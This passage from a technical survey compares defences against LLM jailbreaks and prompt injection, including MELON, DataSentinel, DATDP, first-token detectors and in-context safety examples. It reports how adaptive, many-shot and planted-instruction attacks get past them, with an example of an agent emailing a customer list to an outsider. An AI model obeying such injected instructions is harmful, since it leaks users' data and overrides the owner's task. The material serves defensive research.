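The penalty is smallest when harmful requests move towards refusal and harmless ones move away from it. Averaged over the eight models, compliance with a separate set of harmful requests fell from 9.8% under the original prompt to 1.6%, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. A change in the refusal threshold alone can't explain this, because it would have reduced one error by increasing the other.

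When Zheng and colleagues removed this part of the penalty and kept the part that trains the model to recognise harm, compliance was still 7.8%. That supports their view that recognition wasn't the main problem. They also replaced the matched harmful requests with commands from AdvBench, which differ in format from the harmless ones. The tuned prompt was just as protective, but the models' ordinary answers got worse, which is mild evidence for using matched pairs.

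DRO needs access to the model's internals, so developers who can only write text prompts can't use it. When the researchers converted the tuned numbers back to the nearest words, they got almost exactly the original prompt.

### Asking the same question many times

*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector, DATDP, whose prompt contains no examples. It asks a model whether a message could be dangerous to answer or could be an attempt to trick it. The model reasons step by step and ends with "yes" or "no". DATDP repeats the question 25 times with Llama-3-8B, or 5 times with the more consistent Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each "yes" adds 2 points and each "no" subtracts 1. DATDP blocks the message if the total is positive, which happens when more than a third of the votes are "yes".

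The repetition and the weights do different jobs. Suppose a garbled attack draws a "yes" half the time, an ordinary message draws one a fifth of the time, and the votes are independent:

| Rule | Attack blocked | Ordinary message blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One vote | 50% | 20% |
| Majority of 25 votes | 50% | Under 0.1% |
| More than a third of 25 votes (DATDP) | 95% | 5% |

Repetition improves the separation by averaging out the randomness in single answers. The weights then lower the threshold so that the better separation is used to catch more attacks. Neither repetition nor weighting helps when the model makes the same mistake every time.

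The attacks came from Best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes many randomly garbled copies of a harmful request until one gets through. Both models are now superseded. DATDP blocked these shares of messages:

| Messages | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,045 published jailbreaks | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 new jailbreaks that had worked on Llama-3-8B | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 159 plain harmful requests | 100% | 98.7% |
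| 250 normal messages | 0% | 0.4% |

As a detector, Llama-3-8B blocked nearly all the jailbreaks that had worked on it when it was answering prompts. Some of this success probably comes from the jailbreaks' odd capitals and scrambled words, which make a prompt look suspicious. Llama missed none of the published jailbreaks but missed two of the plain requests, both for misleading political articles. The detector's question is about danger, which may not clearly cover such articles. A labelled example might fix that, but Armstrong and colleagues didn't try one.

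The false positive rates are uncertain because the test used only 250 normal messages. The 95% intervals extend to 1.5% for Claude and 2.2% for Llama, which could mean many false alarms when real attacks are rare. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that DATDP makes this kind of jailbreak about 500 times harder. This estimate assumes that an attacker's later attempts would fail as often as those in the test, but nobody had adapted the test attacks to the detector.

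### Asking once, without examples

Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, provide a simpler baseline. They asked GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B to label each request "safe" or "unsafe", with a one-line prompt and no examples. They compared the results with Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2 that Meta fine-tuned on about 10,000 prompts and responses. All three have since been superseded. On XSTest, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones written to look unsafe, their published precision and recall imply these rates:

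| Detector | Unsafe requests flagged | Safe requests flagged | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, prompted | 99% | 76% | 1.6 |
| Llama Guard, fine-tuned | 83% | 15% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 97% | 11% | 3.1 |

Llama-2 caught nearly all harmful inputs because it flagged nearly all inputs, including harmless ones. Fine-tuning cut its false positives by four fifths, but mostly by raising its threshold for flagging an input, since the separation between harmful and harmless inputs rose only from 1.6 to 2.0. Using a stronger model made a much bigger difference.

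On ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, Llama Guard missed 60% of the unsafe ones and GPT-4 missed 17%. But more than half of the requests GPT-4 flagged were safe, as were three quarters of those Llama-2 flagged.

GradSafe uses examples without putting them in a prompt. It takes two safe and two unsafe requests, pairs each with the reply "Sure", and calculates how training on that pair would change the model's weights. It then flags new requests that would change certain weights in a similar way to the unsafe examples. With Llama-2 as the base model, it beat Llama Guard on both tests. Increasing the unsafe examples from two to ten raised its average score from 0.911 to 0.932 (out of 1), while extra safe examples made no real difference. Results also varied much more between random choices of two unsafe examples than between choices of five. However, GradSafe works too differently from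 prompting for these results to settle how many examples a prompt needs.

### Classifying by a written policy

Training models to follow policies clearly helped in a test OpenAI ran on its safeguard models in October 2025. The task applied several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, while the general-purpose models they were built from scored about 32%. GPT-5 with reasoning, a much larger model, scored 43.2%.

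The advantage was smaller on public tests. On ToxicChat, the safeguard models reached F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9%, compared with 76.7% and 75.9% for the underlying models and 81.0% for GPT-5. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe messages caught. GPT-4's F1 in the GradSafe test was 60.4%, but the comparison is loose because its one-line prompt contained no policy.

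None of these tests compares a policy with examples to the same policy without them, so OpenAI's advice to include four to six examples is not based on a published result. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform the safeguard models.

### Prompted and trained detectors on the same data

BrowseSafe++ compares current models, all given the same detection prompt, with BrowseSafe-Guard, a trained detector with only 0.8 billion parameters. The test set has 9,175 pairs of web pages, most built around injections found on real websites. The pages in a pair are identical except that one contains the injection. Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard on 29,500 other pairs from the collection. Part of the training loss penalises the detector when it doesn't score an attacked page sufficiently higher than its clean copy.

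The rates below are for HTML pages. Half the pages contain attacks, so the published accuracy and false positive rate determine the share of attacks flagged.

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Clean pages flagged | Separation, HTML | Separation, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, trained | 98% | 1.4% | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
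| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 80% | 4.0% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 are fairly close in how well they separate attacks from clean pages. They look like very different detectors mostly because Sonnet 5 flags pages more readily. The obvious examples to give Sonnet 5 are therefore clean pages that it wrongly flags, while Opus 5.5 needs examples of attacks that it misses.

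The trained detector performs much better than GPT-6 Astra on HTML. On Markdown, a plainer text format, its separation is only slightly better, and its lower false positive rate (7.4% against 15.1%) comes mostly from a higher threshold. The detector also had an advantage because it was trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages.

Trained detectors often do worse on unfamiliar attacks. In *PromptSleuth*, a fine-tuned detector missed no attacks in one test and 85% in another. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested two detectors with the same architecture that were both fine-tuned on prompt injections. One caught only 8% of indirect injections, with a 4.2% false positive rate. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of ordinary text. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that the best detector depended on the kind of attack and how many false positives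 were allowed.

Retraining a detector on the right attacks can greatly improve it. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 13.6% of the attacks before retraining, with 0.08% false positives and a separation of about 2.1. After one pass through the training data, it caught 87.6% with 0.05% false positives, a separation of 4.4. After three passes it caught 92.9%, but false positives rose to 4.7% and the separation fell to 3.1.

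These studies compare either prompted detectors with trained ones or the same detector before and after training. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) also tests five classifiers before and after fine-tuning on the same data. No known study from 2025 or 2026 tests a detector without examples, with examples and after fine-tuning, all on the same data, though one may exist. The closest is Rapid Response (2024), in which a fine-tuned guard beat a few-shot guard on the same attacks.

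Until somebody runs that comparison, the choice depends mostly on how much labelled data a developer has. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy-reading model where the rules are subtle, labelled samples are scarce and speed matters less than a good explanation. That describes the bicycle shop, which has a few dozen logged attacks at most. It can start with a written policy and a few boundary pairs, and save the messages its staff relabel to train a classifier later.

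## Comparing the model's behaviour under different prompts

A detector reads a message and labels it. A developer can instead run the message under two prompts and compare what the model does. Let *x* be the input, *A* and *B* the prompts, and *f*(*A*, *x*) the model's behaviour on *x* under prompt *A*. If *D* measures the distance between two behaviours, the score is

*d*(*x*) = *D*(*f*(*A*, *x*), *f*(*B*, *x*)).

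The application flags the input when the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

"Behaviour" can mean the whole reply, a tool call or the probabilities the model gives to its next word, and this choice affects which differences a comparison can detect. A reply that gives out the bicycle shop's discount code and one that withholds it may share most of their words, so a general measure of text similarity could score them as nearly identical. If the shop checks for the code itself, it doesn't need a second run, because it can block any reply that contains the code. A comparison is most useful for behaviour that is sometimes legitimate, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, where the shop can't tell from the output alone whether something is wrong.

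### Setting the threshold

The shop can set the threshold using ordinary traffic alone. If it runs 1,000 ordinary messages under both prompts and sets the threshold so that ten of the distances exceed it, the false positive rate should be about 1%, though with only 1,000 messages the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The shop still needs a set of attacks to find out how many this threshold catches. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms. Only better prompts or a better distance measure will separate attacks from ordinary messages more clearly.

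Models often answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Before comparing *A* with *B*, the shop should run *A* twice on the same messages. If the two runs of *A* differ as much as a run of *A* differs from a run of *B*, the score mostly measures chance. The threshold also depends on the model version and the exact wording of both prompts, so the shop must set it again whenever either changes.

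### When agreement is the warning sign

Whether agreement or disagreement between the runs is suspicious depends on what the second prompt changes. If it only adds a rule, like the shop's rule about job titles, disagreement is suspicious.

If the second prompt removes the user's request, the model's actions in an ordinary run should change completely, because that request led to them. An action that appears in both runs is therefore suspicious, since it must have some other cause, such as an instruction hidden in a web page.

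A test for disagreement between two runs of the model assumes that an attack affects them differently, while a test for agreement assumes that it affects them in the same way.

### MELON: removing the user's task

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, use agreement to protect agents against prompt injection. Their method works as follows each time the agent is about to act:

1. In the normal run, the agent proposes its next tool calls based on the user's task, its own earlier actions and everything its tools have returned. The system holds these calls back.
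2. In the masked run, the same model receives only the tool results, merged into one text. A neutral task replaces the user's: summarise the text, and follow any instructions in it.
3. The system stores any tool calls that the masked run proposes, without carrying them out.
4. It turns every call into a short description, converts the descriptions to vectors, and compares each held call with each stored one. If the cosine similarity of any pair exceeds 0.8, it stops the agent. Otherwise the held calls go ahead.

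The reasoning is that a successful injection cuts the link between the user's task and the agent's next action. In symbols,

*P*(action | user's task, earlier actions, tool results) ≈ *P*(action | tool results).

In an ordinary run, removing the user's task should make the action much less likely.

In the masked run, the model sees tool results but no user request, so it may stray from its neutral task, treating the results as a pattern to continue and making plausible but arbitrary tool calls. Zhu and colleagues prevent this with two few-shot examples. In one, an inbox contains only a remark about somebody's hobby, and the assistant summarises it without calling a tool. In the other, a file contains a request for a weather report together with data that a tool has already fetched, and the assistant creates the report without fetching the data again.

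These samples do the opposite of a safety example by teaching the model to obey instructions in the material it reads. This is necessary because the masked run can expose a planted instruction only if the model follows it. Zhu and colleagues don't test how much the samples contribute on their own.

The system stores earlier calls because the agent may reach the planted task at different steps in the two runs. In the normal run, it may finish the user's task first, while in the masked run it has no other task and goes straight to the planted one. If the system compared only the calls proposed at the same step, it would miss the match.

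### A worked example

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop asks an agent to read the day's emails and send a supplier, Rossi, the new delivery address. One of the emails may contain a planted instruction to send the customer list to an outsider. The similarity scores below are invented.

| Situation | Normal run proposes | Masked run proposes | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted instruction | Email to Rossi | No call | n/a | Email goes out |
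| Agent ignores the planted instruction | Email to Rossi | Email to outsider | 0.70 | Email goes out |
| Agent obeys the planted instruction | Email to outsider | Email to outsider | 1.00 | System stops the agent |

For emails, MELON compares only the recipients, because two versions of the same theft could have different subject lines. For payments, it compares the recipient and the amount.

The second row shows why MELON doesn't raise an alarm every time the masked run calls a tool. Here the masked run follows the planted instruction, but the agent itself has ignored it and is doing what the owner asked. Stopping the agent would protect nobody and would leave Rossi without the address.

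### What MELON achieved

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 combinations of a user task and an attack, set in a bank, a travel agency, an office and a Slack workspace. They used four fixed styles of injection. These are the averages for GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | ASR |
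|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 69.1% | 16.1% |
| Repeat the user's task after each tool result | 83.5% | 77.9% | 9.2% |
| Ask GPT-4o whether the material contains an injection | 81.4% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| MELON | 68.0% | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| MELON plus repeating the task | 76.3% | 68.7% | 0.3% |

The strongest of the four attacks succeeded 51.0% of the time on the undefended model and 0.95% with MELON. On the other two models, which have also been superseded, the average attack success rate fell from 15.8% to 0.95% for o3-mini and from 28.5% to 1.3% for Llama-3.3-70B.

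MELON's main advantage over the prompted detector is that the agent can keep working when it has ignored an injection. The detector halts the agent whenever it notices one. But the detector also interferes less with clean tasks, and most tasks are clean. If a share *p* of tasks contains an injection, the two defences complete equally many tasks when

68.0(1 − *p*) + 58.8*p* = 81.4(1 − *p*) + 20.8*p*,

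which gives *p* ≈ 0.26. MELON completes more tasks only if attackers reach over a quarter of them. When the system also repeats the user's task, the break-even share drops to about 10%, which is still far more than most products would see. The case for MELON in ordinary traffic therefore depends on its lower ASR, and on how much damage one successful injection can do.

Comparing two prompts roughly doubles the computation, because every step needs a second call to the model. The two calls can run at the same time, so responses should take less than twice as long, but Zhu and colleagues don't report measured times.

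### MELON's false alarms and missed attacks

With GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on nine of 97 clean tasks, or 9.3%. Zhu and colleagues attribute all nine to users asking the agent to follow outside instructions, such as those in a bill or an online to-do list. They regard these as real security risks that a detector should flag. That is reasonable for a to-do list on an unverified website, but harder to accept for a bill that the user has named and asked the agent to pay. The comparison can detect that an instruction came from the material but not whether the user wanted the agent to follow it, so a shop whose agent processes emailed orders would get frequent false alarms.

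With the full design, the ASR for the strongest attack was 0.95%. It rose to 1.75% without the store of earlier calls, to 2.70% when the researchers deleted the user's task instead of replacing it with a neutral one, and to 17.33% when they compared the agent's complete output instead of only its tool calls. Comparing the complete output hides matches because the wording around identical calls differs between runs.

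Varying the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changed the ASR, which stayed between 0.95% and 1.11%. Replacing the summary with another neutral task, such as translation or a grammar check, didn't raise the ASR above 1.43%.

Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In nearly three quarters of them, the attack worked through the text of the reply, for instance by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON compares tool calls, so it can't detect these. In most of the others, the two runs made different calls, often because the normal run already had information that the masked run tried to fetch again.

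### A guarantee with a gap

The paper calls the defence "provable" because of a theorem about a larger version of it. This version performs *n* masked runs, each with a different neutral task, and flags the action if the average similarity exceeds a threshold θ. Let μ be the expected similarity for an attack. If μ is greater than θ, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of missing the attack:

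*P*(miss) ≤ exp(−2*n*(μ − θ)²).

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and *n* = 100, the limit is *e*⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. The same argument gives a limit on the probability of a false alarm if ordinary actions have an expected similarity below θ.

The theorem assumes that the runs are independent and that μ exceeds θ. Either assumption may fail when somebody is choosing the attack. If the attacker finds an input for which μ is below θ, averaging over more runs makes a miss more likely, because the average settles below the threshold. A hundred extra runs per step would also be too expensive for almost any product.

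### A dummy task with a known answer

A developer who already knows the correct behaviour doesn't need to compare two runs. In a known-answer test, the developer tells a separate model to repeat a random secret key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the suspect text. If the key is missing from the output, something in the text has probably diverted the model.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, compared this test with asking the same model directly whether the text contains an injected instruction. They used Mistral-7B, since superseded, and seven kinds of text, including film reviews, text messages and news. The attacks came from NeuralExec, an algorithm that tunes injections automatically. Averaging their results gives:

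| Method, both with Mistral-7B | Clean texts flagged | Attacked texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 95% | 74% |
| Known-answer test | 7% | 91% |

The direct question did worse than chance, since the model flagged clean texts more often than attacked ones. The same model became a fairly good detector when the developer looked only at whether it completed the dummy task. Stronger models answer the direct question much better, so the gap between the two methods may be far smaller with them.

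DataSentinel improves on the test by training the checking model to be easier to hijack. Let *L* measure how far the model is from outputting the key. The training minimises

*L*(clean texts) − *L*(attacked texts),

so the model learns to repeat the key when the text is clean and to lose it when the text contains an injection. Before each round of training, an algorithm revises the attacked texts so that the checking model still outputs the key while the application's own model follows the injection. The checking model therefore practises on attacks designed to get past it. The training took about three hours on one graphics card.

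Afterwards, the model flagged one clean text in 700 and missed at most 7% of the instances of any existing attack that Liu and colleagues tried. Each check took 1.6 seconds and the application's model took 15.3 seconds to run, so checking added about a tenth to the total time.

The clean texts were mostly single sentences or short messages. Real business emails often contain harmless instructions, such as a request to reply by Friday, and a model trained to be easily diverted might fail to return the key on those too. The shop would need to try the test on its own correspondence before trusting the figure of one in 700.

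Liu and colleagues also designed three attacks against DataSentinel. It missed at most 6% of attempts, except when the attacker wanted the application to perform the same kind of task it was already performing. When both tasks were to judge the sentiment of a text, DataSentinel missed 87%. In such cases the attacker can succeed with misleading content instead of a new instruction, and the model can read that content and still repeat the key.

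### Reading the first token

Comparing whole replies or tool calls requires the model to generate them first. Comparing the model's confidence at its first token takes less computation. Before generating that token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the highest of these probabilities is a measure of its confidence.

In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) propose Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), which adds a short instruction before the user's message, such as a reminder that the model is a good assistant. The instruction is meant to raise the model's confidence more on ordinary messages than on jailbreaks, which compete with it for the model's attention. FJD flags a message if the confidence falls below a threshold. It runs the model only once per message, with the instruction included, because the developer compares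 behaviour with and without the instruction when designing the detector.

FJD also rescales the model's raw scores. If *l*ⱼ is the score of token *j*, the confidence at temperature τ is

*P* = maxⱼ exp(*l*ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(*l*ₖ/τ).

Changing τ can reverse the order of two messages ranked by confidence. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, a message with scores of 10, 9 and 1 has a confidence of 0.73 at τ = 1, and a message with scores of 10, 8 and 8 has a confidence of 0.79. At τ = 2, these become 0.62 and 0.58. The second message now has the lower confidence because its probability is spread over more alternatives.

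The table shows how much each step helped on three small models, all since superseded. The measure is AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random jailbreak as more suspicious than a random ordinary message. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. AutoDAN writes readable jailbreaks automatically, and Cipher attacks encrypt the request with a cipher.

| Model and attack | Neither step | Temperature only | Instruction only | Both |
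|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Guanaco-7B, AutoDAN | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2-7B, Cipher | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Vicuna-7B, Cipher | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Guanaco-7B, Cipher | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The instruction accounts for most of the effect. Processing time rose only from 394 to 396 seconds, while a method that runs ten altered copies of each message took 1,568 seconds.

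The AUC of 0.16 is far below 0.5, which means that the signal is strong but reversed. Vicuna was *more* confident on AutoDAN's jailbreaks than on ordinary messages. On the larger Vicuna-13B, the AUC with temperature scaling but no instruction was 0.05, so a detector that flagged high confidence would have scored 0.95, slightly better than FJD's 0.94. The direction of the signal therefore varies with the model and the attack. The instruction made it consistent in these tests, but a developer would need to check that on each new model.

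It isn't clear that the content of the instruction matters either. On Llama-2 with AutoDAN, the instruction to think step by step scored 0.961 and the best safety instruction 0.962. On Cipher attacks, three of the four instructions in the same comparison did slightly worse than no instruction.

### An instruction added to only half the test

*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of direction by training a small classifier for each model. The classifier reads the 50 highest probabilities at each of the first five tokens, 250 numbers per message, and learns from examples to recognise jailbreaks. The method normally adds no instruction. It caught 99.8% of jailbreaks on Llama-2 with under 0.3% false positives, and 93.7% on Vicuna with 11.8% false positives.

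Candogan and colleagues also tested whether the classifier was simply reacting to agreeable openings, which many jailbreaks try to produce. They added an instruction to begin each answer with a fixed agreeable phrase, and Vicuna's false positives fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. This is good evidence that the classifier wasn't simply reacting to such openings, but not strong evidence for adding an instruction, because they added it only to the ordinary messages.

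This result doesn't show what would happen in a product, because an application can't know in advance which messages are ordinary and would have to add the instruction to all of them. That might make the jailbreaks look more ordinary too, and the classifier might then miss them. Checking this would require the true positive rate with the instruction in place, which is missing.

The classifier also depends heavily on its training data. When Candogan and colleagues trained Vicuna's version only on suffix attacks, it caught 98% of new suffix attacks but none of AutoDAN's. Training on AutoDAN alone gave the reverse. The classifier also flagged 67.6% of ordinary coding requests, which were unlike its training data. After the researchers added 200 coding requests to that data, the rate fell to 8.6%.

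Both first-token methods need the model's probabilities, and companies that sell access to a model may reveal few or none of them. Using only the top five probabilities per token, the classifier caught 85% of only 40 attacks on GPT-4, with 9.5% false positives. Neither study covers models that reason before they answer, where the first token belongs to the reasoning and its probability may be a poor guide to the reply.

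### Changing the message instead of the prompt

*JailGuard* keeps the prompt fixed and varies the user's message. By default it combines several kinds of alteration, because no single kind works well against every attack. With the settings described in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), JailGuard makes eight altered copies of the message, collects the responses, and calculates how similar they are to one another. It converts the similarities into divergences and flags the message if the largest divergence exceeds 0.02 for text or 0.025 for images.

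Using the largest value makes the test sensitive, because eight responses form 28 pairs and one unusual response is enough to raise an alarm. A customer who asks the shop to suggest a good Sunday ride could get eight quite different but good answers. The shop should set its own threshold on messages like this rather than copy the 0.02 from another system. The eight extra runs also mean that JailGuard needs much more computation per message than a comparison of two prompts.

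The accuracy of a similar method, SmoothLLM, depends heavily on how an application compares the responses. SmoothLLM runs ten garbled copies of a message and takes a majority vote. When Candogan and colleagues tested it on Llama-2 and based the vote on a search for refusal phrases, it flagged 58% of ordinary instructions and 91% of ordinary questions. The search had apparently treated apologies for garbled text as signs of an attack. When a guard model judged the responses to the same copies instead, SmoothLLM flagged no ordinary instructions or questions and still caught at least 97% of both kinds of attack in the test.

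### Results against attackers who adapt

Nearly all the figures so far come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the comparison. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested MELON again with attacks revised against the defended system. The attack success rate reached 76% for attacks designed without information about MELON, and 95% for those designed with it. The researchers also bypassed DataSentinel, even though its training had included simulated attacks of this kind.

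MELON and DataSentinel both fail when an injection takes over the real run but behaves differently in the checking run.

FJD also failed against an attack designed to get past it. When Chen, Xia and colleagues tuned an attack on Vicuna with full access to the model and the detector, the AUC fell to 0.48, no better than guessing. Attacks tuned on other models did much worse against Vicuna, and the AUC stayed at about 0.9. Chen, Xia and colleagues suggest that developers can limit the problem by keeping the detection method secret. But the attack on MELON got through 76% of the time without any information about how the defence worked, which is a reason not to rely on secrecy.

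Candogan and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They tried to build suffixes that would both jailbreak Llama-2 and leave its first-token probabilities looking normal, and none of their attempts succeeded within 500 steps. However, the attack may have failed because it was weak, since they tried only one algorithm with two random starting points. MELON and DataSentinel also looked nearly perfect until people outside the original teams put more effort into attacking them. None of these studies covers a model released in 2026.

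## Testing the defence against attackers who adapt to it

In-Context Defense (ICD) stopped most of the suffixes that an algorithm had tuned on other models, but far fewer of those that it tuned on the defended model itself. Wei and colleagues ran both tests. In the harder one, the attacker had full access to the model's internals, and the safety examples stayed in the prompt while the algorithm searched for a way past them. They tested AutoDAN in the same way. These are the attack success rates (ASRs) on Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen, all since superseded:

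| Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | ICD, 1 example | ICD, 2 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, suffix from other models | 60% | 39% | 12% | 4% |
| Vicuna, suffix tuned on the defended model | 95% | 85% | 81% | 75% |
| Three-model average, tuned suffix | 65% | 55% | 48% | 40% |
| Three-model average, tuned AutoDAN | 67% | 64% | 56% | 44% |

The examples gave some protection against the tuned attacks, and two of them beat the self-reminder on every model. But three quarters of the tuned attacks still worked on Vicuna, which a developer who saw only the first row would have expected to be nearly safe.

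Even the 40% average may be too favourable to the defence, because Wei and colleagues stopped each search after 100 steps. Nasr and colleagues give the usual length as 500 steps, with 512 queries to the model at each step. They also cite the ICD paper as an example of testing a defence with a general-purpose attack not designed for it. This criticism is slightly harsh, because the search did respond to the refusals in the prompt. On the other hand, people who attack a hosted model rarely have access to its internals, so they usually couldn't run this search on it directly.

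Static and adaptive tests measure different things. Let *Y*(*a*, *g*) be 1 if attack *a* gets forbidden result *g* from the defended model, and 0 if it doesn't. For each result, a static test with *n* fixed attacks reports the average

(1/*n*) · Σᵢ *Y*(*a*ᵢ, *g*).

An attacker with a budget of *B* attempts needs only one of them to work, so the relevant quantity is

max *Y*(*a*ᵢ, *g*), for *i* = 1 to *B*.

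Suppose a static list contains 50 jailbreak templates, and one works on every request while the other 49 always fail. The static attack success rate (ASR) is 2%, but anyone who finds the working template can get every forbidden result. An adaptive attacker can also write attacks that aren't on the list, using each refusal to decide what to change.

### When the attacker supplies examples too

Wei and colleagues also let the attacker put harmful examples in the prompt, after the developer's safe ones. They ran this test only on Vicuna:

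| Safe examples | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 56% |

Two safe examples almost cancel the effect of one harmful example, which fits the idea that the two kinds offset each other. Against ten harmful examples, two safe ones still help, but more than half of the attacks succeed.

Vicuna's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, was 4,096 tokens, which left room for about 15 harmful examples. The 2023 version of GPT-4 could fit more. Without a defence, the attack succeeded against it 1% of the time with five harmful examples and 81% of the time with 20. Context windows have since grown to a million tokens on some models. A developer has to keep the safety examples short because they add to the cost of every request, but an attacker can fill the rest of the window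 in a single message.

There is little recent evidence on whether safe examples still help in long contexts. In the most encouraging result, Chen and colleagues found that a single refusal after the user's request cut Llama-3.1-8B's ASR to 4.2% despite 32 harmful examples. But their prompts were short by current standards, averaging 2,649 tokens on GPT-4o (about 2% of its window) and 5,330 on Gemini 2.0 Flash (about 0.5%), with the refusal included. Nobody seems to have published a test of one refusal against hundreds of harmful examples on a 2026 model, or against an attacker who knows the refusal is there and writes the prompt to get around it.

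*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) tests longer prompts, with up to 512 examples, and finds that long contexts weaken safety training. Some attacks succeeded even when the examples were harmless. Compared with a base model, instruction-tuned models resisted 512 harmful examples better but were more vulnerable after 512 safe ones. This is a reason to doubt that a developer can solve the problem by adding hundreds of safe examples, although the experiment didn't use them as a defence.

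Harmful examples also remain a strong attack on newer models. Hong and colleagues tested an improved few-shot jailbreak that needs access to the model's internals. It was the strongest of the four attacks of this kind on four of the five open models they tried, with attack success rates of 81% to 98%.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who defeated MELON and DataSentinel in their 2025 study, also tested ten other defences. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The options included automated search, reinforcement learning and a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence would break, not how much effort it would take. They also checked the successful attacks by hand.

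The attack success rate (ASR) was above 90% against most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) lists the study among the papers of the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium.

Three of the 12 work through the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's task after the material that the model has read. Both are meant to stop prompt injection. According to Nasr and colleagues, their ASR was as low as 1% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo and above 95% under adaptive search. The results for each model are less uniform. Each cell gives the ASR for a fixed attack, then for a search of up to 800 attempts per scenario:

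| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign, a Llama model trained against injections | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

The 1% ASR comes from a model already trained to resist injections, whose ASR was only 5% without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely helped even against the fixed attack. So for these two defences, the low ASRs against fixed attacks are mostly due to the underlying model.

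GPT-5 Mini is an exception in the other direction. Spotlighting lowered its adaptive ASR from 75% to 47%, or by about 22 of 80 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences offer no improvement over the undefended model, which is too strong for GPT-5 Mini. They expect that a larger budget would defeat it too, but they didn't test that.

Of the 12 defences, the third prompt-based one, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), most resembles a set of safety examples. An algorithm tunes a safety prompt against known jailbreaks, and the developer adds this prompt to every request. Two adaptive attacks reached ASRs of 98% and 96% against RPO.

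RPO also did poorly in the unified evaluation by Hong and colleagues, which ran 20 existing attacks on 11 models with nine defences. Averaged over five open models, the ASR was 37.9% without RPO and 41.2% with it. Under a second judge, RPO lowered the ASR by 0.8 points, which could be chance. The effect varied widely by attack. RPO cut the ASR of two attacks, including the improved few-shot jailbreak, by 36 points each, but raised the ASR of four others by 15 to 26 points. In 17.7% of cases, an answer that was safe without RPO became harmful with it.

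Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences and Hong and colleagues tested nine, but neither group included ICD or Safety Context Retrieval (SCR). The closest evidence on how ICD handles adaptive attacks is still its own 2023 test, whose result is in the same direction as the RPO result but less extreme.

In SCR, as Chen, Wei and colleagues designed it, the developer can add examples of a new attack only after somebody has identified it. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, half of the successful searches took 14 attempts or fewer, so an attacker could find a working attack long before the developer had examples of it to add.

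### Do these defences still stop casual attempts?

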